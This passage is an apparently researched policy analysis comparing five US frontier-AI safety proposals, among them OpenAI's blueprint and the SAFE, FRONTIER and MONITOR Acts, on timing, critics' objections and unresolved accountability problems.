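The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after SAFE became law, but most of the bill's measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, California had not yet passed SB 53 and the Senate had not voted on the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to hire the evaluators and write the standards, and duties that begin before anyone can enforce them would mostly produce paperwork. But some parts need less preparation than others. Khan considers transparency rules the most ready item in OpenAI's blueprint, because SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already provide templates, and whistleblower protections among the easiest to legislate. Both could begin within a few months. The draft could also start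 tests of biological and cyber capabilities before the limits on growth, because those limits depend on much newer science.

### Do the designs go too far, or not far enough?

People who think all five proposals go too far usually begin from the principle that companies should be free to experiment unless somebody can show serious harm. Adam Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* defends a general version of this principle. On this view, even OpenAI's mild blueprint is a mistake, because it makes companies wait for an official test before anything has gone wrong. The harm from waiting is also hard to see, since nobody can name the patients whom a delayed model would have helped.

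The principle works well for harms that a company can repair and a court can value in money, but badly for harms from published weights or a new pathogen, which are close to those the five designs target. The objection would be much stronger against a law that also covered chatbots' tone or office software.

A second objection is that the rules would protect the largest companies from competition. All five proposals focus on the most advanced models, so most start-ups would be exempt. However, Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Whether a start-up could afford them depends on where the threshold is set and how the costs are divided, and the blueprint specifies neither.

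The July FRONTIER Act tried to soften this with tiers. It required companies to publish and audit a safety framework once they reached $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and to retain a verifier once they reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that spends $1 billion on AI can probably pay an auditor, so this objection looks weaker against a tiered bill than against one with a single threshold.

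Some supporters of regulation worry more about rigid rules than strict ones. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act. He thinks that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place" would fail, and prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. This approach is more flexible, but catastrophes are too rare to measure a verifier's results by, so in practice the government would have to judge the verifier's methods.

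Others think the designs fall short. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. The letter sets three minimum conditions for a federal law: the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards; audits must be mandatory and independent; and states must stay free to set stricter rules.

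OpenAI's blueprint does not meet the condition on states, and its auditors would mainly check whether developers followed their own frameworks. Anthropic's framework also lets developers write the rules they must follow. The revised FRONTIER Act protects stronger state laws but, according to Hashim and colleagues, has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR makes approval binding, which makes it important who writes the criteria and who pays the verifiers. SAFE appears to meet all three conditions.

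*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a more practical complaint about the July bill. One new office would write the rules, license and supervise verifiers, review incident and risk reports, adjust thresholds, collect fees and advise on emergency orders, and it could easily fail at most of these tasks. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint on the same grounds, because it would give CAISI, a young institution, several unfamiliar tasks at once.

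The most radical critics would reject SAFE too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should jointly halt the development of superhuman AI, because nobody knows how to control it. If they are right, testing each model is inadequate, since one undetected failure could be fatal. An American law also can't stop a project in another country. Their conclusion depends on a much higher estimate of the danger than most of these proposals assume. The government could at least tighten SAFE's limits on growth if evidence began to support that higher estimate.

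### What each design leaves unresolved

**OpenAI's blueprint** does not settle the conflict between flexibility and accountability. CAISI could take on new duties and revise its methods as AI changes, but it would develop those methods with the companies it tests, and the blueprint gives no procedure for public comment or appeal. The harm from this is limited while CAISI can only advise, but would grow once auditors and courts relied on the same methods and states could no longer set their own. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their text.

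**The SAFE AI Act draft** leaves the same conflict open with much more at stake, because its regulator could limit how fast a whole industry progresses. Its sponsors promise both a law "built to adapt" and due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The final text will have to specify how a company or a citizen could challenge such a limit, and on what evidence a judge would decide.

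**The revised FRONTIER Act** and **the MONITOR Act** do more to spread authority, but they weaken accountability somewhat. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private body chosen and hired by the developer would therefore decide what the public should accept. Under the bill, Congress's auditor would report every year on whether verifiers are independent, which would help detect lenient ones but would not make anyone answer for a particular judgement.

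MONITOR risks repeating what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After a disaster, the developer could point to the government's approval, the regulator to the verifier's report, and the verifier to what the developer had disclosed. Both bills could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to recheck a sample of each verifier's work and sign its own statement explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

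**Anthropic's framework**, in its most restrained version, does not resolve the conflict between decentralisation and flexibility. An outside evaluator has to identify the danger, the agency has to decide to sue, and a judge has to agree. Each of them protects a developer from the others' mistakes, but any of them can also prevent a response to a new kind of risk. Anthropic could make a response easier without giving the agency unlimited discretion. If government scientists disagreed with an evaluator, the agency could appoint a second evaluator at random, give it 14 days and full access, and act on its finding.
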